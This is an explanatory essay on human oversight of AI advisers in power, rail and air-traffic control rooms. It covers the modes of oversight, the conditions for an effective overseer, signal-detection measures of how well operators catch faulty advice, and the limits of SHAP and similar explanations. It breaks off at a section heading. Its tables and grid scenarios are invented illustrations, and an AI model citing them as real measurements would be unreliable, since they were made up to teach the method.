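# Trust, transparency and explainability as preconditions for human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure

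## AI in the control rooms of power, rail and air traffic

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger life or seriously disrupt society, such as electricity, water, gas, rail and air traffic. Operators in control rooms watch these systems around the clock and decide what to change when something goes wrong or is about to. Software has helped them for decades. Some of it now learns from data, and it forecasts what will happen and proposes what to do, as well as reporting the state of the network. The operator remains responsible for the result. Human oversight means that a person monitors such an AI system and can reject, correct or stop what it does. The person with this duty, called the overseer, is usually a control-room operator.

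Mistakes do more harm in these control rooms than in most uses of AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrast a bank, where a failing model may send someone a needless fraud alert, with a utility, where a failing control system may cut off power or water. They argue that US infrastructure companies are adopting AI for core operations faster than anyone is building safeguards, much as utilities connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since. They also expect AI to displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to step in as events unfold. If they are right, oversight is becoming harder just as lawmakers come to depend on it. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats energy and transport as high-risk fields.

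### What the operators decide

The engineers in a power grid's control room steer the flow of electricity, fit maintenance work into the day and, above all, prevent blackouts. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French transmission operator RTE, describes a job that relies more on study and judgement than on set procedures. The typical problem is an overloaded line. The current heats the conductor, which expands and sags, and if this goes on too long, protective equipment automatically disconnects the line. Its current shifts at once to neighbouring lines. These may overload in turn, which can lead to a large blackout.

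The grid must therefore be able to withstand the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, even when every line is within its limits. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, because if one of N elements fails, the other N−1 must still carry the load. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 units of power and each carrying 60. If one fails and the power has no other path, the other must carry 120, so the operator has to act while every reading on the screen still looks normal.

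A grid operator can change how lines connect at a substation, raise or lower generation, limit some consumption or draw on batteries. Switching is quick, while starting a power plant can take hours. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Operators mostly look for a remedy by hand, guided by experience, and test it in a simulator before they use it.

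When a train breaks down on a busy line, a railway dispatcher has minutes to change the speed, route or platform of the trains behind it. Each change affects other trains further along and later in the day. For example, letting an express pass may make a regional train late. A poor choice delays trains but should not cause a collision because, as Mussi and colleagues point out, the signalling system works independently of rescheduling. Overseers in a grid control room cannot rely on such a clear separation.

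Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers, and the number of aircraft they can safely watch limits the sector's capacity. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector in two and when to merge two quiet ones. Splitting takes extra staff, while merging frees staff but gives the remaining controllers more aircraft. Supervisors make some of these decisions an hour or two ahead, for instance when the military has reserved airspace, and others within minutes, such as when a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector fills up. Mussi and colleagues found that supervisors have no integrated tool to support these decisions and work from information scattered over several platforms.

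### AI that forecasts, recommends or acts

Forecasting AI estimates the future state of a network and leaves the response to people. Such systems are in daily use. Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that electric utilities use them to predict demand and rank maintenance jobs, and Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* lists expected arrival and departure times among the railway's applications. Even forecasting raises a problem for oversight. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why. Outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

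Some AI systems go a step further and recommend an action, which a person accepts, changes or refuses. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART, a traffic planning tool, for flights at three Washington-area airports. The launch is part of an $875 million programme. Critics say the programme will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

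Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes software that combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find places where demand could exceed capacity. Specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. The managers who can refuse a recommendation are therefore two handovers away from the specialists who reviewed the data. It is also unclear whether the specialists or the software produce the recommendations. Pope writes that the specialists send them, but the FAA wrote in its launch announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, that the platform's data streams "produce recommendations".

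The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures cover advice that managers accepted. Judging the oversight would also require knowing how often they rejected advice and how often they should have. More than two dozen lawmakers had called for a pause and asked how the agency tested the tool for safety and trained its staff. Pope notes that the November announcement did not address those questions.

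German railways also have a system that recommends actions to dispatchers, which Zieger and Richta (2025) described as a pilot at DB InfraGO, the company that manages Deutsche Bahn's tracks, in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. Software could already detect conflicts between trains, but dispatchers still relied on experience to resolve them, and the assistant was meant to help. DB InfraGO has since put it into service in four busy regions, including the Frankfurt area and the line from Munich to Lindau, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. The assistant only gives advice and is not responsible for the final decision or the safety check. However, new recommendations arrive every minute, so a dispatcher would have sixty seconds to examine each batch before the next. The system also relies less on learning than the label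 "AI" suggests. Its core is mathematical optimisation, with other AI methods around it, according to Richta's *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*.

Power grids are at an earlier stage. One transmission operator has GridOptions, a tool that makes recommendations, in its control room, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes such deployment as only beginning. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more research on AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

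Some AI systems are designed to control the network directly, while a person monitors them, adjusts their settings or takes over. In power, rail and air traffic, such systems are largely at the research and planning stage. Railway operators are exploring systems that would detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out, while supervisors review performance and adjust settings such as which trains take priority. For airspace, Mussi and colleagues outline designs ranging from AI that acts only after a human approves to AI that redraws the sectors itself, with people able only to revise the result afterwards. Researchers train and test such systems in simulators, including Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

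Grid companies, at least, are in no hurry to go further. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The AI that PJM has deployed so far includes a tool that helps staff review applications from new power plants, a task far removed from operating the grid.

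### An assistant at the grid operator's desk

An AI assistant that advises a grid operator might forecast at 16:00 that a line will overload at 17:00, and recommend reconfiguring a substation so that lines now joined at one connection point are divided between two. Current spreads over all available paths according to their electrical properties, so the operator cannot send it down a chosen line but can move some of it off the threatened line by changing the connections. If the switching takes ten minutes, the operator has until 16:50 to decide. A power plant that takes two hours to start would have had to be called on by 15:00, so it is no longer an option.

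Before then, the operator has to judge whether the forecast is right and whether the new layout is safe. The layout may relieve one line but break the N−1 rule elsewhere, so that the next failure overloads a different line. A maintenance crew may also be working in the substation that afternoon without the assistant's data showing it. Given time, a simulator can check the layout against the N−1 rule, but it can't show whether a crew is there.

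The assistant may also give no reason that the operator can follow. Engineers write a conventional program as rules or equations, and a specialist can trace which of them led to a given output. A learned model gets its behaviour from training. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model tries actions in a simulated grid, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, to favour the actions that kept the power lines within their limits. An engineer can inspect every number without finding a rule such as "split this substation when the wind picks up in the north". Researchers call such a model a black box, though it can be very accurate.

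Psychologists who study operators use "situation awareness" to mean perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a grid operator sees the load on a line rising, understands that evening demand and an outage further north are the cause, and expects the load to exceed the line's limit around five o'clock. An operator who had read only an AI system's recommendation would not know any of this.

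Mental workload, the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up, is already high in grid control rooms. Marot and colleagues describe operators with dozens of screens, overwhelmed by information and with few indications of what to do about it. An assistant that picks out the urgent problem and suggests a remedy could remove much of that load. But operators also learn their grid by searching for remedies, and Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could erode this expertise, with potentially catastrophic consequences when the system fails.

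The third concept, automation bias, is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which an operator trusts the AI's recommendations too much and neglects the manual steps needed to relieve a congested line, and failures cascade into widespread outages. The scenario shows why an operator may not be much of a safeguard, even with the power to reject the AI's advice.

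### The claim that operators must understand and trust

Researchers and network operators commonly respond to these worries by requiring that the AI be trusted, transparent and explainable. Trust is the expectation that a system will help achieve one's goals in an uncertain situation. Transparency is the availability of information about the system, and explainability is its capacity to give a person understandable reasons for an output. According to Mussi and colleagues, systems that rely solely on black-box models often fall short in safety-critical operations, "where human operators must understand and trust AI decisions". Marot and colleagues had already called explainability "a must" in running a grid, and gave it as one reason for keeping humans in charge. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say GridOptions should demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability before anyone explores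 giving the AI a larger role. Antoine Marot of RTE is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent of one another, but they come from people who know control rooms well.

Mussi and colleagues qualify the word "must" elsewhere in the same article. They allow that operators may not need to understand the underlying algorithms, provided the AI's actions are safe. They also write that explainability alone does not ensure that people learn effectively, and that evidence on how transparency affects response time, workload and situation awareness is limited. These points are consistent with explanations being useful, but give little support to the view that nobody can oversee an AI system without them.

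At least three claims about trust, explanation and oversight need to be tested separately. The first is that trust or explanation is *necessary*, meaning that no one can oversee the AI assistant well without it. This would be false if an operator who distrusted the assistant and got no reasons from it still reliably caught its bad switching advice by running the simulator. The second is that explanation is *sufficient* for good oversight. This would be false if an operator read a clear explanation and still approved bad switching. The third is that explanation *helps*, which neither case would refute. Testing it requires comparing operators with and without explanations, on both sound and faulty advice, under realistic time pressure.

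A grid company would act differently depending on whether it considers explanations necessary for human oversight, merely helpful, or sufficient. If they are necessary, it should keep black-box models out of the control room, however accurate they are. If they merely help, it can ask whether the money would be better spent on a faster simulator or a second operator on the night shift. If it believes they are sufficient, it will add an explanation panel to the screen and assume that oversight is taken care of, even if the operator has ninety seconds to read the explanation and no authority to refuse the model's recommendation.

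## What makes human oversight effective, and how to measure it

Operators cannot oversee an AI system if they lack the time or authority to reject its advice. What else they need depends partly on how they divide the work with the system.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways of combining AI with human oversight in critical infrastructure. With a human *in the loop*, the AI cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over. A human *in command* sets the goals, the safety limits and the rules for handing a case to a person, and the AI works within them. When humans are *out of the loop*, the AI runs without routine human involvement. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this for jobs that people are too slow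 to do, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, provided that engineers have built in safeguards. The protective equipment that disconnects overloaded lines already operates automatically, though it doesn't use AI.

Sharma and Pursiainen place network reconfiguration in the approval mode because mistakes can do major harm. The assistant that recommends a new substation layout at 16:00, with a decision due by 16:50, would belong in this mode. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the operator to confirm one. At that speed, the operator would have nearly all of the fifty minutes for checking. Approving every action works only if the operator can check recommendations as fast as they arrive, which is harder for a railway dispatcher who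 receives new ones every minute.

Unlike approval, monitoring requires the operator to notice a bad action among many good ones without a prompt. If the operator is distracted, switching goes ahead under monitoring but not under approval. Neither outcome is reliably safe on a grid, since the line will overload at 17:00 if nobody approves the remedy.

Both modes become harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks step by step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person cannot approve every action an agent takes, and that monitoring an agent requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. This requirement is hard to meet in a control room, because a good grid AI may well find switching sequences that no operator would have tried. The fact that a sequence is unusual is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to stop the AI.

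A person in command exercises oversight by setting rules in advance. A grid company might forbid switching wherever a crew is at work, require every layout to pass an N−1 check, and require human approval for anything that affects more than two substations. People can write these rules without time pressure, but they have to foresee the situations in which the rules will apply. Sharma and Pursiainen stress that infrastructure crises often exceed what designers anticipated, and they expect operators to switch between modes or use several at once. Their allocation is a sensible starting point but not much more, because they base it on earlier literature and technical standards rather than on trials with operators.

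### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of the person in any of these roles. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has:

- *causal power*: the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
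- *epistemic access*: sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would lead to;
- *self-control*: the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through;
- *fitting intentions*: the will to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is morally responsible and also wants to do the job properly.

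The substation example can test each condition. Suppose the assistant's layout relieves the threatened line but breaks the N−1 rule elsewhere, and the assistant will carry out the switching at 16:50 unless the operator rejects it. An operator who meets all four conditions runs the simulator, sees the problem, rejects the layout and finds a better one.

An operator who lacks only causal power still sees the problem and wants to prevent it, but the reject button merely files a comment and the switching goes ahead. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, gives a real example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but some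 local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

If the operator lacks only epistemic access, the button for refusing a proposal works, but the simulator is down and the screen shows only the proposed switching. The operator has no grounds for refusing this layout rather than the sound one proposed an hour ago. Refusing every proposal would stop the bad switching, but it would also block every good remedy.

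An operator lacks self-control if they have seen the simulator's warning and intend to reject the layout after a phone call, but fall asleep fourteen hours into a shift. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control is difficult to remove on its own because an overseer who stops paying attention soon stops knowing what is going on, an overlap that Sterz and colleagues acknowledge.

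Finally, the operator may be able to intervene, informed and alert, but unwilling. If every rejection requires a written justification and managers hold rejections against staff, the operator may let the layout through. The EDPS sees a failure of intentions in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments from 2016 to 2019. Staff could in theory override the debt notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy. Unwillingness may not be the only explanation, however, because many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly and may not have known which ones were wrong.

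The bad layout goes through each time, which is good evidence that reliable oversight needs all four conditions. An operator might still stop it by luck, for instance by pressing the wrong button. It is harder to test whether the conditions are also sufficient, because the definition of epistemic access already contains the word "sufficient". If an alert, well-meaning operator with full authority misjudges the layout, one can always reply that the operator did not know enough. Sterz and colleagues argue that this vagueness is justified because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

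*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write software, notes that Sterz and colleagues do not empirically validate a universal test. It recommends checking the conditions against a record of what happened rather than a policy document. The EDPS adopts the conditions only as necessary ones, which seems the safer reading. However, its version is somewhat less precise because it replaces self-control with the "agency" to override the system, which is hard to distinguish from causal power.

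Explanations mainly affect epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and match them to the four conditions. They expect an understandable system, including one that explains its outputs, to improve only epistemic access. They expect ten other factors to improve it too, including expertise in the task and a chance to form one's own view before seeing the AI's output. Training is the only factor they expect to help with all four conditions. These are reasoned expectations rather than measurements, and explanations might also have indirect effects, such as making an operator more complacent. Even so, an explanation cannot give an operator control over a system if the controls don't work.

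Explanations are also only one way for an overseer to learn about a system. In the example, the simulator shows the N−1 violation but doesn't explain the assistant's advice. The EDPS adds that explanation methods typically clarify routine decisions but may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases, when an overseer most needs to know them.

### From one overseer to a chain of them

In March 2026, Gaube, Langer and colleagues, a group that included two of Sterz's co-authors, shifted the definition of effective oversight from the overseer to the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a grid company could not show that its oversight works just by describing a capable, well-informed operator. It would have to show that the oversight leads to fewer or milder failures.

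Gaube and colleagues also divide the overseer's knowledge into parts that can fail separately. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the substation example, the control room may have no record of the maintenance crew, the record may be in a window that nobody opens, or the operator may read it and wrongly conclude that the switching won't affect the equipment the crew is working on. An explanation drawn from the assistant's own data might help with interpretation, but it cannot mention a crew that the data leave out.

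Forms of oversight also differ in how much a person must do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving "synergy", where the human and the AI together outperform either alone. An operator who can competently run the grid after the AI crashes may still be bad at spotting mistakes that look plausible.

The framework divides these duties among several people. In its air traffic example, controllers accept, change or override recommendations as they arrive, while supervisors watch the load across sectors. Developers study logs of accepted and rejected advice and retrain the models, and compliance staff can suspend a system. This complicates the four conditions, which Sterz and colleagues wrote for a single person. Suppose specialists review the data behind a recommendation and a manager elsewhere decides whether to follow it. If the manager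 cannot see what the specialists saw, and the specialists cannot stop the action, nobody has both the knowledge and the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues left out group responsibility for simplicity but thought their definition could accommodate it.

Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. They also accept that people may be unable to oversee many interacting AI agents in real time and would then have to set limits before deployment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops a version of that approach, but acknowledges that agendas, inspection records and revision trails can make an organisation look in control even when no one is. A company therefore needs a way to check whether anyone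 is actually in control.

### Measuring oversight quality

Oversight quality is how well an overseer stops faulty outputs and lets sound ones pass, both in time. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how overseers detect faulty outputs. This method, which comes from perception research, separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it.

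With each recommendation, the operator picks up some evidence that it might be faulty, such as an odd reading or a simulator warning. Faulty recommendations tend to produce more of this evidence than sound ones, but the two kinds overlap. The operator rejects a recommendation when the evidence passes a certain threshold. Rejecting a faulty recommendation is a *hit*, and accepting one is a *miss*. Rejecting a sound recommendation is a *false alarm*. The hit rate H is the share of faulty recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound ones that the operator rejects. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution:

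d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for faulty recommendations and the average for sound ones. When d′ is zero, the operator cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the operator's threshold for rejecting a recommendation, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means the operator is reluctant to reject. The formulas assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty recommendations and one for sound ones.

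*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses why people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, and argues that the hit rate alone can mislead. In one task, most images stay on a screen for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten stays for 1,120. Viewers get worse at reporting the longer ones within three minutes. They may have become less able to see the difference, or more reluctant to respond. False alarms help distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when people demand more evidence before responding. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, the explanations can't be told apart. The distinction matters to a grid company because an operator who cannot see the faults may need better information or a shorter watch, while one who sees them but doesn't report them may need different instructions.

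### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. An operator judges each recommendation twice, once with an explanation and once without.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty recommendations rejected (hits) | 30 | 25 |
| Faulty recommendations accepted (misses) | 20 | 25 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (false alarms) | 95 | 38 |
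| Total errors | 115 | 63 |
| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| Criterion c | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Without explanations, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) about −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of 1.53. With explanations, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.04) about −1.75, which gives a sensitivity of 1.75. The explanations therefore make the operator better at telling faulty advice from sound advice, and they nearly halve the number of errors. But the higher criterion shows that the operator also accepts the assistant's recommendations more readily. This increases misses by more than the gain in sensitivity reduces them, so 25 faulty actions now pass instead of 20.

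Total errors are a poor measure of oversight here. An operator who accepted every recommendation without looking would make only 50 errors, fewer than in either column, but would stop none of the wrong recommendations.

Which column is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm is 20k + 95 without explanations and 25k + 38 with them, so explanations increase the total once k exceeds 11.4. If a false alarm means a few minutes of extra work and a miss can black out a region, k is surely far higher than that. Judged by results, this grid would be safer without the explanations.

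However, it would be a mistake to remove the explanations straight away, because the improved sensitivity would allow a better result if the operator were more cautious. With explanations and a threshold low enough to bring false alarms back up to 95, the model predicts that the operator would stop about 34 faulty recommendations, more than in either column. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its account of the theory that people can adjust their criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. The company could therefore keep the explanations and train its operators to reject recommendations more readily, but it would have to test whether busy operators would keep this up.

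Caution also has drawbacks. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected harm under the same model stops about 48 of the 50 faulty recommendations, but also rejects roughly 500 of the 950 sound ones. An assistant is of little use if more than half of its good advice is rejected. The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it happens. Rejecting a sound layout at 16:10 creates some extra work, but rejecting it at 16:49 may leave the line with no remedy.

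The table also omits time and severity. An operator who rejects a bad layout at 16:55 is credited with a hit, even though it is too late to carry out a better one before the overload. The five extra misses might be trivial, or one of them might start a cascade. A real trial would need more data, because with only 50 faulty recommendations, a drop from 30 hits to 25 could easily be chance. Since serious faults should be rare in practice, researchers would probably have to plant them in a simulator.

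### Why attitudes are not enough

It is much easier to ask operators whether they trust the assistant, understand its explanations or feel in control, but their answers describe attitudes. In the invented example, the operator might sincerely report more trust and better understanding when given explanations, and the questionnaire results would look like a success even though five more faulty actions went through.

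Attitudes are still worth measuring, since an operator who dislikes a tool may never open it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found trust in the AI among the criteria for evaluating decisions across power, rail and air traffic. But a trust score cannot replace a hit rate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects causal power with overseers' perception that their contribution is meaningful, but an operator could have that perception even when their actions have no effect on the system.

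Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking for it. The easier way is a checklist, which an auditor could use to confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. However, an operator could meet all these requirements and still never catch a fault. The other way is to observe overseers as they monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Such tests are expensive and need specialists, and the results may not apply to another control room. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing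 where a checklist gives no clear answer.

Researchers have already run tests of this kind outside control rooms. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The researchers used signal detection theory to measure how well people caught errors, and found that both the information people received beforehand and its presentation during the task significantly affected their performance. Checking extracted information online is very different from running a grid, but the same measures would apply.

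Any such test requires someone to know which outputs were faulty. Langer and colleagues point out that this can be impossible to settle for fairness, because people define it in incompatible ways. Grid companies have an advantage because a simulator can show whether a layout breaks the N−1 rule, even if the operator rejected it. The simulator can't show whether the layout would have endangered a maintenance crew.

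## Transparency, interpretability and explainability: what an overseer can be shown

Engineers can show a grid operator many things about an AI assistant, from the structure of its model to a list of the inputs that raised a forecast. People call nearly all of this "transparency" or "explainability", but an operator who has to decide by a deadline can use only some of it.

### One without the other

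Transparency concerns the information available about a system, while explainability concerns the reasons a person gets for an output. Those reasons often come from a method that engineers add to an opaque model. An interpretable model needs no such method because it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output.

A system can be transparent without being explainable. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reveals the architecture of a neural network but does not make its outputs any clearer to a controller. Knowing the number of layers does not help the controller understand why the tool would turn one aircraft and not the other. The reverse happens when a vendor summarises the reasons for a decision but keeps the algorithm secret.

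An interpretable model may not be transparent. Suppose a supplier's overload alarm consists of three if-then rules that the supplier keeps as a trade secret. Anyone could understand the rules, but the operator never sees them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts such a secret model as a black box, along with models too complicated for any human to understand.

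Authors and regulators use these words differently. Cartocci and colleagues give the example of the published architecture, then reserve "transparency" for systems whose workings people can inspect and understand directly, such as decision trees. The neural network isn't transparent by that definition. The EU's aviation safety agency treats explainability as one part of transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that some researchers call automation transparent when its user doesn't notice it, as with a remote-controlled robot so responsive that the operator seems to be handling the object directly. A company offered a "transparent" system should therefore ask what will be on the screen.

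### Models simple enough to follow

An interpretable model of the threatened line might consist of a starting value and five rules. The starting value is 70% of the line's rating, the load on an ordinary day with little wind and no maintenance. The model adds 10 points for strong wind, 4 if a neighbouring line is out for maintenance, and another 16 if both conditions apply, because the wind power then has fewer paths to take. High evening demand adds 6 points and local solar power subtracts 2. When all these conditions apply, the forecast is 104%. An operator can see at once that postponing the maintenance would remove 20 points and lower the forecast to 84%.

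Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black boxes explained by a second model. The second model cannot represent exactly what the black box computes, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may get the reasons wrong. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Because those two factors are correlated with race in the data, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the original model does not contain.

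Rudin argues that the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate than interpretable models, is a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities. She cites a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, which used data including repair tickets, inspection results and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models it found used only a few meaningful inputs.

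This is good evidence for forecasting failures, where engineers have months to improve a model. It is weaker evidence for choosing a sequence of switching actions from a huge number of combinations, which researchers train grid agents to do by reinforcement learning. Rudin accepted that some applications might need a black box but had not yet found one that did. That supports asking a grid company to try a simple model before it buys a complicated one, but it does not show that a simple model will always be good enough.

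Interpretable models also let people see what a model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, does not account for how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. An operator who reads the five rules can see that none of them mentions a maintenance crew. But someone using an interpretable model still has to work out the options and the trade-offs between them, as Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*

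### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

If a neural network makes the forecast, there are no rules to read. Engineers often turn to feature attribution, which divides one output among the inputs that went into it. SHAP, a widely used method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, needs the model, the inputs for one forecast and some background data for comparison. In an invented example, the operator might see this:

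| | Share of the line's rating |
|---|---:|
| Base value | 70% |
| Wind | +18 |
| Maintenance outage | +12 |
| Demand | +6 |
| Solar | −2 |
| Forecast | 104% |

The base value is the model's output for the background data, usually an average over many past cases. Here it is the load on the ordinary day with little wind and no outage. The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. For an input i out of n inputs, the formula is:

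φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes to the forecast. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when it has today's values only for the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when input i joins those in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

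Four inputs can be added in 24 orders. Suppose the network has learned exactly the five rules. Demand then adds 6 points in every order, and solar subtracts 2. Wind adds 10 points in the twelve orders where it comes before the outage and 26 in the twelve where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 18. The outage adds 4 points when it comes before the wind and 20 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 12. The Shapley values split the 16 points from the combination equally between wind and the outage, so the operator can't see from them that the combination had an effect of its own.

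Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind with three properties. They sum to the model's output, they give nothing to an absent input, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input adds more, whatever the other inputs are. The proof does not specify which baseline to use for the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that a different baseline can change the attribution completely while the model and its prediction stay the same. Suppose the display compares today with yesterday, which was just as windy but had no outage and was otherwise ordinary. The base value is now 80%, wind contributes nothing and the outage contributes 20 percentage points. Both displays are correct, but the first shows why the load is higher than usual, while the second shows why it is higher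 than yesterday.

The designers choose the background data that SHAP compares a forecast against, and the operator may never hear of this choice. For example, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses SHAP to explain forecasts of electricity demand to operators, with a background of 500 samples balanced by season and temperature. Each bar in the explanation shows how far an input moves the forecast from the average forecast for those samples, so an operator who reads it as "more than yesterday" would misread it.

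Inputs that move together cause more trouble. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove that a redundant input can shift the credit among all the others. Suppose the network receives readings from two wind stations that always agree. If the calculation takes their agreement into account, each station gets about 7.7 points and the outage rises from 12 to 14.7. The forecast is still 104%, but the outage has replaced wind at the top of the list. Designers can instead calculate as if the inputs were independent, but the method then tests the model on impossible combinations, such as a storm at one station and calm at the other. The explanation then depends on how the model handles cases absent from its training data.

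LIME, another attribution method, makes small changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the results, but its explanations can differ from one run to the next, as *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) notes. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs). *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can assign zero to an input that matters for a prediction and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one.

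### Why postponing the outage may not give 92%

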